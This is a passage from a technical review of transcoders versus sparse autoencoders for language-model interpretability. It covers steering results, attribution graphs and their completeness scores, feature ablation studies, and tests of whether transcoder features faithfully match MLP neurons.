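| GPT-2 Small | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.139 | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.197 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.115 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.152 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.146 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.202 |

The transcoder beats the plain SAE by about one percentage point and trails the TopK SAE by slightly less. It also beats the plain SAE on the study's other three models. In a second task, making the model prefer true answers to questions that often elicit misconceptions, it beats the plain SAE on all eight models.

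The fair SAE to compare with a transcoder depends on the transcoder's activation function. Kaneko and colleagues took the plain SAE and the transcoder from earlier papers that used ReLU. If they kept ReLU for both, the transcoder does better in the matched comparison. The half-trained version of their own method, which is in effect a TopK transcoder, scored 0.155 on GPT-2 Large, a little below the TopK SAE's 0.162, though it had twice as many active features. The differences are small in both comparisons.

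These transcoders also differ from those in most of the literature. Each seems to predict the entire residual stream after the next block, including the attention layer's contribution, instead of a single MLP layer's output. They therefore avoid the limit on removal, because everything in the stream has to pass through their features. There seems to be no published comparison of steering with SAEs and with ordinary MLP transcoders.

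Ablation gave a clearer result than steering. Kaneko and colleagues set each dictionary's most active features to zero, between one and eight at a time, and measured how much further the model's predictions moved from the original. On all eight models, the effect was larger for the transcoder than for either SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.142 for the transcoder, 0.122 for the TopK SAE and 0.100 for the plain SAE. The transcoder's strongest features evidently matter more to the output, but it still steered less well than the TopK SAE on the models in the table.

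The training target made a bigger difference than the choice between SAE and transcoder. In the sparse-to-sparse method, each layer's features learn to predict the next layer's features, and the last layer's features learn to reproduce the model's output predictions. Training runs backwards from the last layer, so information about the output shapes the earlier features. This method came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In the remaining one, an SAE that also trains on the model's output came first. Both results fit Arad and colleagues' argument that a feature's effect on the output matters most for steering.

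The matched comparison leaves out how much inserting the dictionaries degrades the model. Kaneko and colleagues measure every change relative to a model that already contains the dictionaries, with no error terms added back. On GPT-2 Large, inserting the transcoders in every layer raised perplexity by 11.8 percent before any steering. Someone using them in practice would have to accept that increase or add the error terms back.

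### Training a transcoder for steering

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, accept the replacement and train it to behave well under steering. Their motivation is that steering often has side effects. For example, pushing a model towards one behaviour can make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

Their method replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and trains it together with a temporary steering vector. The training has three goals:

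- With steering on, the model should show more of the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its responses to a set of harmful requests should stay close to those of the original model.
- With steering off, its predictions should match the original model's throughout.

The researchers then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit a new one with an existing steering method. The new vector acts on a fixed set of transcoder features, and they scale it to the same nominal size as an ordinary steering vector.

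The experiments steered models towards corrigibility, here meaning a stated willingness to accept correction or modification. Yu and colleagues measured side effects on 1,073 harmful requests from three collections that they had not used in training. With a steering vector trained only for corrigibility, the original Gemma 3 4B complied with 42.5 percent of these requests. With the transcoder in place, it complied with 14.4 percent, and steering towards corrigibility worked about as well as before. On Gemma 3 12B, compliance fell from 35.0 to 12.9 percent.

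A transcoder can therefore be a good place to steer a model, at least after training for that purpose. But the main comparison both moves the steering into a sparse set of features and gives the model extra training on how to respond to harmful requests while it is being steered. Ordinary transcoders have had no such training, so the result doesn't show that they would cause fewer side effects than SAEs. Training an SAE towards the same three goals would help separate the benefit of the transcoder from that of the training.

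## Tracing circuits and intervening on them

In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which features activate which others between the prompt and the next token, then edit the features to check the answer. Steering experiments also change a feature, but they look only at what the model writes, without tracing the steps in between. Transcoders have an advantage in circuit analysis because a short formula describes the connection between two transcoder features, and most of that formula depends only on the trained weights.

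### How one feature activates another

Take a feature $i$ in an early layer's transcoder and a feature $j$ in a later one, both at the same token. Feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. Feature $j$ has encoder direction $e_j$ and bias $b_j$. The residual stream is a sum, so if the early transcoder is accurate, the stream before the later layer is roughly

$$r = a_i\,d_i + (\text{everything else}).$$

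Most models divide the stream by its overall size, $s$, before the MLP layer reads it. The value of feature $j$ before its activation function is then

$$e_j \cdot \frac{r}{s} + b_j = \frac{a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)}{s} + (\text{everything else}) + b_j.$$

The first term on the right is the direct effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$. Without the rescaling, it is $a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, the form that Dunefsky and colleagues derive. The activation $a_i$ changes from token to token, but the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every input.

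Suppose $d_i = (0.5, 1, 0)$ and $e_j = (2, 0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. On a token where $a_i = 4$ and $s = 2$, feature $i$ contributes 4 × 1.5 / 2 = 3 to feature $j$. On another token with the same $s$ but $a_i = 2$, it contributes 1.5.

Removing feature $i$ can lower feature $j$'s activation by an amount different from its contribution. If feature $i$ contributes 3, everything else contributes 0.5 and the bias is −1, feature $j$ has an activation of 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. Removing feature $i$ leaves −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the activation falls by 2.5 instead of 3. Removing feature $i$ would also change $s$, which the formula treats as fixed.

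Features can also affect each other across tokens, through attention. An attention head copies information from an earlier token after multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, and scales the result by an attention weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Ignoring the rescaling again, the effect of feature $i$ on feature $j$ through one head is

$$\alpha\,a_i\,(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\,d_i).$$

The part in brackets again depends only on weights, but the formula takes $\alpha$ as given, even though $\alpha$ depends on both tokens. A circuit built this way can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token rather than another.

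### Why SAE features need gradients or patching

Now suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it. The layer's neurons sit between the two sets of features, so a dot product of directions is no longer enough. A common estimate multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the gradient of the later feature:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i} = a_i\;e_j^{\top} J(x)\,d_i,$$

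where $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian and feature $j$ is active. The Jacobian depends on which neurons are active, so the connection has a different strength on every token.

The toy layer from earlier shows how much it can change. Let the SAE before the layer have a citation feature with decoder direction (0, 1). The table gives the effect of one more unit of this feature on the layer's surname output, and the effect of one more unit of the first input coordinate, which is positive for Polish surnames and negative for English ones:

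| Token | $x$ | Effect of citation | Effect of first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surname in a citation | (3, 1) | −1 | +1 |
| Word in a citation | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| English surname in a citation | (−3, 1) | −1 | −1 |

A higher first coordinate strengthens the surname output on the first token but weakens it on the third, so someone who studied only the first token would wrongly conclude that it always strengthens the output.

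Gradients can also miss large effects. At $x = (1, 3)$, the layer's surname output and its gradient are both 0. Yet removing the citation, which changes the input to $(1, 0)$, raises the surname output to 1. Patching would detect this effect because it involves changing the feature and running the layer again. But a patching result, too, holds only for the input tested. Averaging over many inputs gives a general figure but hides how the connection works on any one of them.

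In the toy transcoder, an earlier feature that writes (0, 1) has a dot product of −1 with the encoders of both the Polish and English surname features, and +1 with the encoder of the citation feature. These three dot products are the same for every input and explain the whole table. A citation weakens whichever surname feature is active, and has no effect on the surname output if neither is active. The effect still depends on the input through which features are active, but a reader can see that directly.

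The weights belong to the transcoder, not the model, so if the transcoder computes a different function from the MLP layer, its connections describe that other function. An SAE gradient is messier, but it passes through the model's actual MLP layer.

### Circuits in GPT2-small

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to work out what a feature does from weights, activations and token positions, without seeing the tokens in any text that activates it. This made them less likely to see a circuit just because they expected one.

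In one case they picked a random feature in the ninth of GPT2-small's 12 layers, found a token where it fired strongly, and traced the largest contributions backwards. The contributions at that token came from first-layer features for semicolons, and one at the token before came from a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966. Others came from a feature for an opening bracket a few tokens earlier and, between the bracket and the year, a feature whose meaning wasn't obvious. That last feature's strongest connections by weight came from two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. They guessed that the original feature fires on semicolons in citations, and its top examples turned out to include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

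In the surname step, the fixed weights showed that both kinds of surname activate the feature. Patching on that text couldn't have shown this, because the text had only one name at that position.

The better-known example is GPT2-small's ability to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) had already traced much of this ability to neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced that layer with a transcoder and ran the prompt with every starting year from 1700 to 1799.

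They looked at the features whose activations varied most across the prompts. The strongest paths into these features began at first-layer features for two-digit numbers and ran through a single attention head in the layer before. The same connections stood out when they used only the weights, which is striking because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers. To see how the features affect the output, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the vectors the model uses to score next tokens. The features raise the scores of later years and also lower those of earlier ones.

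The comparison between the transcoder and neurons kept only the $k$ features or neurons with the highest variance, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. The transcoder did better when fewer than 24 features or neurons were kept. Recovering most of the original performance took only a handful of features but many more neurons.

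Performance then dropped sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th feature, which raises the scores of all years about equally. They found this feature only after seeing the drop, and they also report results without it. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original layer. The experiment shows that a transcoder can give a shorter description of a known circuit than neurons can. However, it has no SAE baseline, and Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a few case studies are not a systematic test.

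### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues turned this kind of tracing into a standard procedure. They start from a replacement model, which uses transcoders in place of all the MLP layers. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so they also make a local version for each prompt. This version keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors that the original model had on that prompt, and adds back each transcoder's error at every token, so its output exactly matches the original model's.

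The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the output token (or several likely ones). Each edge is a direct effect of the kind derived above, summed over every route through attention heads. With attention and normalisation fixed, these effects are exact, and one backward pass per target node computes them.

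A typical graph comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The prompt ends "Someone who handles financial records is", and Qwen3-14B continues with "an". Features for handling financial records activate features for the word "accountant". These activate other features that make the model output "an", the article that fits "accountant", before it outputs the noun itself.

The full graph is far larger than this summary. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept up to 4,096 feature nodes per prompt, then removed the weakest until the graph retained 80 percent of node influence and 95 percent of edge influence. Each graph took about four minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model. To read a graph, people usually group similar features by hand, so two people could summarize the same graph differently.

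### Scoring a graph

Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them. A graph whose influence comes mostly from error nodes explains little. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, and Zhuo and colleagues give the scores' definitions.

Both scores use the absolute values of the edges into each node, divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The completeness score measures the share of each node's direct incoming influence that does not come from errors, averaged over all nodes with more weight on those that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to the token embeddings rather than to error nodes.

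Suppose the output receives 60 percent of its influence from feature A, 30 percent from feature B and 10 percent from an error node. Feature A receives 80 percent of its own influence from embeddings and 20 percent from errors. Feature B receives half from each. The replacement score is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.63.$$

The output, A and B have non-error shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the completeness score is

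$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.81.$$

Completeness is usually much higher than replacement, because errors compound along a path. If 90 percent of the influence at every step comes from features or embeddings, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, remains after five steps.

Zhuo and colleagues computed both scores for the four cross-layer transcoders that they trained on Qwen3-8B-Base:

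| Method | Active features per token | Average FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.271 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.290 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK with ten features in every layer | 360 | 0.276 | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Letting the layers compete for active features raised the replacement score by 0.04, although it lowered average FVU by only half a percentage point. They attribute the gain to better reconstruction. Part of it may come from the hard middle layers, where FVU improved by more than the average. But JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score despite having the worst FVU in the table, and they attribute that score to its larger number of active features. More active features provide more paths that bypass the error nodes, but they also give a person more to read, so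 replacement scores, like FVU, are comparable only at similar L0.

The scores are averages over 100 prompts, without margins of error. Qwen predicted the next word correctly on all of them, and the word was always rare and hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. Graphs of Qwen's mistakes might be less complete. Even with the best method, nearly 40 percent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

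### What skips and cross-layer features change

All four dictionaries in that table are cross-layer transcoders, so it can't show whether cross-layer features produce better graphs than single-layer ones. The formulas show how each design changes a graph. A cross-layer feature in layer $\ell$ writes to every later MLP output, so before layer $\ell'$ it has written the sum of several decoder directions. Ignoring the rescaling, its direct effect on feature $j$ in layer $\ell'$ is

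$$a_i\; e_j \cdot \sum_{m=\ell}^{\ell'-1} d_i^{\,m}.$$

Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths because one edge replaces what might otherwise have been a chain of similar features in successive layers.

A skip connection also lengthens the reach of each feature. Suppose feature $i$ is in one layer, feature $j$ is two layers later, and the layer between them has a skip transcoder. Part of what feature $i$ wrote passes through the skip matrix, so its effect is

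$$a_i\; e_j \cdot (I + W_{\mathrm{skip}})\,d_i$$

instead of $a_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$. The effect still splits into an activation and a fixed weight, so skips keep the main advantage of transcoders for circuit analysis. They also reduce reconstruction error, which should leave less influence for the error nodes. But the extra influence travels through a matrix that nobody has interpreted. If the graph folds it into the edges between features, the replacement score counts it as explained.

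There is very little evidence on whether skips or cross-layer features help in practice. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues compared graphs on a single prompt by cumulative influence, the share of total influence that the top-ranked nodes account for. One prompt is too few to show how either change affects graphs in general. As noted earlier, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found no improvement in graphs from skips on GPT-2.

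### Testing a graph by editing features

A complete graph could still be wrong about the original model, because it describes a local model with fixed attention on one prompt. To test the graph, researchers can change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does this for the choice between "a" and "an", using plain transcoders on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always choose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually gets both articles right. For each prompt, the researchers automatically selected planning features, which had to be active on the prompt's last token and either promote the planned noun or have that noun in at least five of their ten top examples. They set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by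 five on prompts it had answered wrongly.

On prompts that call for "an", the edits had the effects expected from the graphs. Removing the planning features lowered the probability of the correct article, and amplifying them raised it sharply, even in models that usually get "an" wrong. Amplifying random features active on the same token did not have this effect. Neither edit had much effect on prompts that call for "a", which may be because "a" is the model's default and only "an" requires planning. The graphs support this explanation, since planning features accounted for more of the influence when the model correctly chose "an".

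The paper also tests a connection between features. According to the graphs, "accountant" features work largely by activating features that promote an article. So the researchers repeated the edits while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect on the output. The edits became much weaker, and amplification now hurt as often as it helped, so the intermediate features do matter, as the graphs implied. This is better evidence for a graph than ablation alone, because a feature can be important for reasons unrelated to the edges drawn from it.

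The results for rhyming couplets were more mixed. In the graphs, features for a rhyming sound at the end of the first line led to the rhyme at the end of the second. The researchers multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and a new rhyme's by 7, values they found by manual search. In the larger models, about 40 percent of the couplets then ended in the new rhyme. This is a fairly strong effect, since unedited models rhymed only about 60 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model complete the line again with the new rhyme's features still amplified, it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the edited one. The features control the rhyme, but the model doesn't plan the line around them, even though they are active a whole line early.

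### Circuits for an agent's memory

Mao and colleagues used the same Qwen transcoders on a more practical problem. Some AI agents keep notes about their users between conversations. The model extracts facts ("write"), decides whether to add, update or delete a note ("manage"), and answers questions from the notes ("read"). When an answer is wrong, it is often unclear which step failed.

They built 200 graphs for each step and model size. From most of these graphs they chose the ten features that mattered most often, and on the remaining 30 percent they set those features to zero. The "gap" columns below show how much more this changed the probability of the model's chosen token than zeroing ten random active features in the same layers. The table also shows how often the replacement model and the original chose the same next token, and the KL divergence between their predictions:

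| Model | Same next token | KL divergence | Gap, write | Gap, manage | Gap, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In most cases, ten of the thousands of features active on a prompt had a large effect, so the features chosen using the graphs do matter. But random features are an easy baseline, since most active features probably matter little. A harder test would compare the chosen features with the most strongly active ones, or with features from an SAE.

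The gaps are smaller in the 8B model than in the 4B model, partly because it spreads the computation over more features. Zeroing 100 features instead of 10 raised the 8B model's gap for writing from 0.224 to 0.358 but hardly changed the 4B model's.

The agreement figures look surprisingly good, with the replacement model differing from the original on only two to four of 150 prompts. By comparison, accuracy fell by 8 to 12 percentage points when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLP layers of an image model with transcoders. In describing their agreement test, Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the replacement model included the error terms. If it did, near-perfect agreement is guaranteed even for a poor transcoder, and the small differences could come from rounding, since the experiments used a low-precision number format.

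This affects the paper's main conclusion. In the smallest model, the features for writing and reading had almost no effect, which the paper takes as a sign that small models learn to manage notes before they can reliably extract facts. The high agreement is meant to rule out bad transcoders as the cause, but it can't do so if error terms were included, because the relevant information might be in those terms, where editing features can't change it. Note management also came before fact extraction in two Gemma 3 models with different transcoders, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of one set of transcoders.

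The interventions also kept attention fixed, so they tested the graph under its own assumptions. In normal use, changing a feature can change later attention patterns, and the total effect could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

A diagnostic that reads the circuit features of each step still identified the failed step 76.2 percent of the time without any labelled training examples, compared with 67.4 percent for a trained probe on the model's hidden states and 73.1 percent for a language model that judged the written record of the steps. Mao and colleagues used the circuits for diagnosis rather than steering because amplifying the features for writing and reading proved fragile.

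### When ablation changes nothing

As described earlier, Deng and colleagues ablated transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B while it translated English words into Spanish, French or German. On some prompts, they could set essentially all of the most active features to zero without changing the translation. They found groups of features with a measurable effect for only seven of the 11 words.

For those seven, they tried to switch the language of the answer by removing one language's features and amplifying another's. This succeeded about 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for residual-stream SAEs. The gap is large, but the experiments differed in more than the dictionary. For transcoders, they lowered the threshold for grouping features, left out the step that removes very common features, and used a different steering strength. Residual-stream SAEs also have the advantage of controlling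 the whole stream.

Deng and colleagues partly blame the error terms, but another cause may be that they chose features by activation rather than by influence on the output. In the formula for a direct effect, a large $a_i$ contributes little if $d_i \cdot e_j$ is close to zero, so the most active features on a prompt need not be the ones that produce the answer. However, their feature groups did contain the language features that other researchers had selected by hand and shown to have an effect. An attribution graph of the same prompts would help separate the two explanations by showing how much influence came from error nodes.

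### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Ablation works much better when a single MLP layer is known to perform the computation. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP layer at position 18, which write to a small set of directions in the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for the same mechanism in three public transcoders. Most of the features that write to those directions closely matched one of the 28 neurons. Ablating these features' contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

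The transcoders also contained features that write to the same directions without closely matching a neuron, and these had no strong effect. Reading circuits from weights can therefore be misleading, because a feature that writes in the right direction may contribute little to the result.

The experiment is among the clearest cases in which editing transcoder features in one layer disables a specific ability. However, the search began with neurons that other researchers had already found. The result shows that the transcoders preserved a known mechanism, but it doesn't establish that someone with only a transcoder would have discovered it, or that the features are more useful here than the 28 neurons.

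### Circuits from SAE features

Before attribution graphs, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate term, so the model still produced its original output, and used gradients to estimate how much each feature mattered. The original MLP layers still ran between the SAEs.

A connection between SAE features comes from the model's own layer, but it holds only near one input, and the graph doesn't show how the layer's neurons produce it. A connection between transcoder features holds for all inputs, but it comes from a substitute for the layer. The narrow range of SAE connections may not matter much to someone explaining a single answer. Transcoder connections are more useful for predicting how a model will behave on untested prompts, provided the substitute is accurate on those prompts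 too.

None of these studies builds both kinds of graph for the same prompts and tests them with the same edits, so the choice between them rests mainly on the formula and on convenience. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that MLP-output SAEs may be the better basis for attribution graphs, but they didn't test this.

### Circuits from neurons

The formula for a direct effect also applies to neurons in an ungated MLP layer, without a transcoder. Each neuron has one input direction and one output direction, so the effect of neuron $i$ on neuron $j$ in a later layer is $a_i\,(v_i \cdot k_j)$, an activation times a fixed weight. A transcoder provides sparser and more readable units than these neurons.

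The formula fails for neurons in gated layers. Except at high activations, a gated neuron's input direction is a mixture of two directions that varies with the token, so its connection to an earlier neuron varies too. Transcoder features avoid this problem in every model because their encoders are always linear before the activation function.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the methods used for transcoder graphs to ordinary neurons. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, the resulting circuits were as sparse and faithful as those built from trained features in some settings.

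Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the replacement scores of neurons and transcoders on 30 prompts, with the same number of active units per token for both. Between about 10 and 100 active units, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Whether a transcoder gives a more complete graph than the layer's own neurons therefore depends on how it was trained. With all its neurons active, the layer scores a perfect 1 because nothing is left for the error nodes, but the graph would be unreadable.

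The replacement score is also a poor guide to how well a replacement model predicts text. Shabalin and Piotrowski group it with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and their corrected neurons did better than transcoders on KL divergence despite a worse FVU.

Neuron graphs have also produced circuits that people can read. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neurons behind Gemma 3 27B's expressions of distress, which the model produces when a user keeps rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced the effects of a steering vector for distress and had a language model discard neurons that didn't fit the theme. One remaining neuron fires on words such as "apologies" and makes the model more likely to write "apologize". The method required no dictionary training, but filtering by theme would make almost any circuit look coherent.

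## Whether transcoder features match what the layer computes

A circuit built from transcoder features describes the original model only if the transcoders and the model compute their outputs in the same way, and a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same list through different steps. Transcoders limit the problem by matching each layer's output separately, so each one can differ from the model only in how it computes a single layer's output.

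Olah's note, which is informal and preliminary, gives a small example. The layer outputs the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons easily. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

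$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The layer processes $p$ like any other input. But the transcoder needs three active ordinary features to reproduce the layer's output on $p$, or just the new feature, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature's activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder's output is exactly right. If the first coordinate is lowered to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The memorised feature's activation drops to 0.9, so the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), provided no other feature switches on. Someone who planned this edit from the transcoder would expect lowering the first coordinate to weaken three outputs, but in the real layer it weakens one.

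Olah found that whether a transcoder memorises a repeated data point depends on the product of how often the point repeats and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Real training text is full of repeated passages, such as software licences. The language model may well have memorised some of these too, in which case a transcoder feature for the passage would be correct. The feature alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

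### A model whose units are known

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by training a language model whose MLP layers are already sparse. Each layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also readable. Explanations written by a language model predicted their activity with 86.6 percent accuracy, compared with 60.5 percent for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

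The researchers trained a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, the same as the layer itself. To score them, they took each neuron's true output vector $u_i$, found the most similar decoder direction $r_j$ in the dictionary, and averaged the cosine similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

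If a layer had two neurons, and their closest features had cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, the score would be 0.7.

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also had a lower normalised squared error, 0.01 against 0.038. For comparison, I expect 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional space to score about 0.24.

 The SAE is therefore well above chance but a long way behind the transcoder.

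The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of active features or the way the dictionary chooses them. These are averages over three training runs:

| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Similarity, transcoder | Similarity, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
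| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The SAE's failure is surprising because this layer is well suited to an SAE. Every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and the SAE was large enough to learn all of them. Instead, it learned other directions that gave a fairly low error. The researchers attribute this to an SAE being free to use whatever directions are geometrically convenient, while a transcoder also has to compute the output from the input.

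One objection is that the transcoder was bound to do well because the layer has the same form as a TopK transcoder. The researchers reply that with four or 16 active features, or with the other selection rules, the transcoder no longer has exactly the layer's form, yet its similarity is still at least 1.5 times the SAE's. This only partly answers the objection, because in every variant each unit still has one input direction and one output direction, and a rule picks the strongest few. The gated layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama fit that description much less closely. The model tested is also tiny, with five layers, and was trained on children's stories.

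Even under these conditions, the transcoder did not recover the layer's neurons. Copying all 8,192 of them would have given zero error, but the transcoder reached an error of 1 percent with output directions that match at 0.709 and input directions that match at only 0.564. A transcoder can evidently reproduce a layer's output very accurately without learning quite the same neurons.

### Features without a matching neuron

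The correct features of a real model are unknown, but a transcoder's features can be compared with the layer's neurons. Ye and colleagues compared the decoder directions of the Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with the output directions of that layer's neurons. They checked by hand that pairs with higher cosine similarity tend to fire on similar text, then called a pair aligned if its similarity was above 0.9 and unaligned if it was below 0.3.

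Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 66 percent had no neuron above 0.3, and only 3.2 percent had one above 0.9. Of the neurons, 41 percent had no matching transcoder feature. An annotator judged 28 percent of a sample of the unaligned transcoder features to be conceptual, compared with 32 percent for the aligned features and 16 percent for the unaligned neurons.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have either split polysemantic neurons into simpler concepts or invented features that the layer doesn't have. A direction that mixes $n$ perpendicular neurons equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, so the cosine falls below 0.3 only when $n$ is at least 12. This narrows the first explanation, because the unaligned features can't be simple mixtures of two or three neurons.

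The count of unmatched features may also be too high. Ye and colleagues' formula uses the largest positive cosine, but a gated neuron can have strongly negative activations. A feature that copies these would point in the opposite direction to the neuron and be counted as unmatched.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for both readings. On a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", one of their transcoders had features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red", although no neuron in the layer is so specific. Four neurons together reproduce the decoder direction of one such feature with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder seems to have recovered a real concept from polysemantic neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses this concept, and most of their other evidence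 suggests that transcoders invent features.

### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron. They require a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment. In most of the 13 public transcoders they studied, these features form a separate cluster, so the threshold isn't arbitrary.

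Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features. These are the figures for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with 262,144 features, two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

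Most of the active features on a token at this depth are thus slightly altered neurons. However, the paper's headline figure of over half of late-layer activations doesn't hold for every transcoder. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, the share exceeds 50 percent in seven of the 13 transcoders and is as low as 14 percent in one for Qwen 3 1.7B. The share is usually lower in early layers. Attribution graphs follow the same pattern, with neuron features making up roughly 40 percent or more of the nodes in late layers and at most a third in early ones.

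In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as the neuron it copies, so it covers only some of the text that activates the neuron. Neurons are easiest to interpret at their strongest activations, so a more selective copy could be easier to interpret than the neuron itself.

Features outside this group are also somewhat related to the neurons. When a feature of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder on that layer fired, its closest neuron was among the 128 most active neurons 63 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

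### Comparing responses to small changes

A feature could resemble no single neuron and still capture something the layer does. Shabalin and Piotrowski test for this with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the layer's matrix $A$ and the transcoder's matrix $B$, treated as long lists of numbers:

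$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

Olah's memorised point shows what the measure can detect. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the layer and the memorised feature have the Jacobians

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The alignment is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3)$, or about 0.58, although the transcoder's output at $p$ is perfect.

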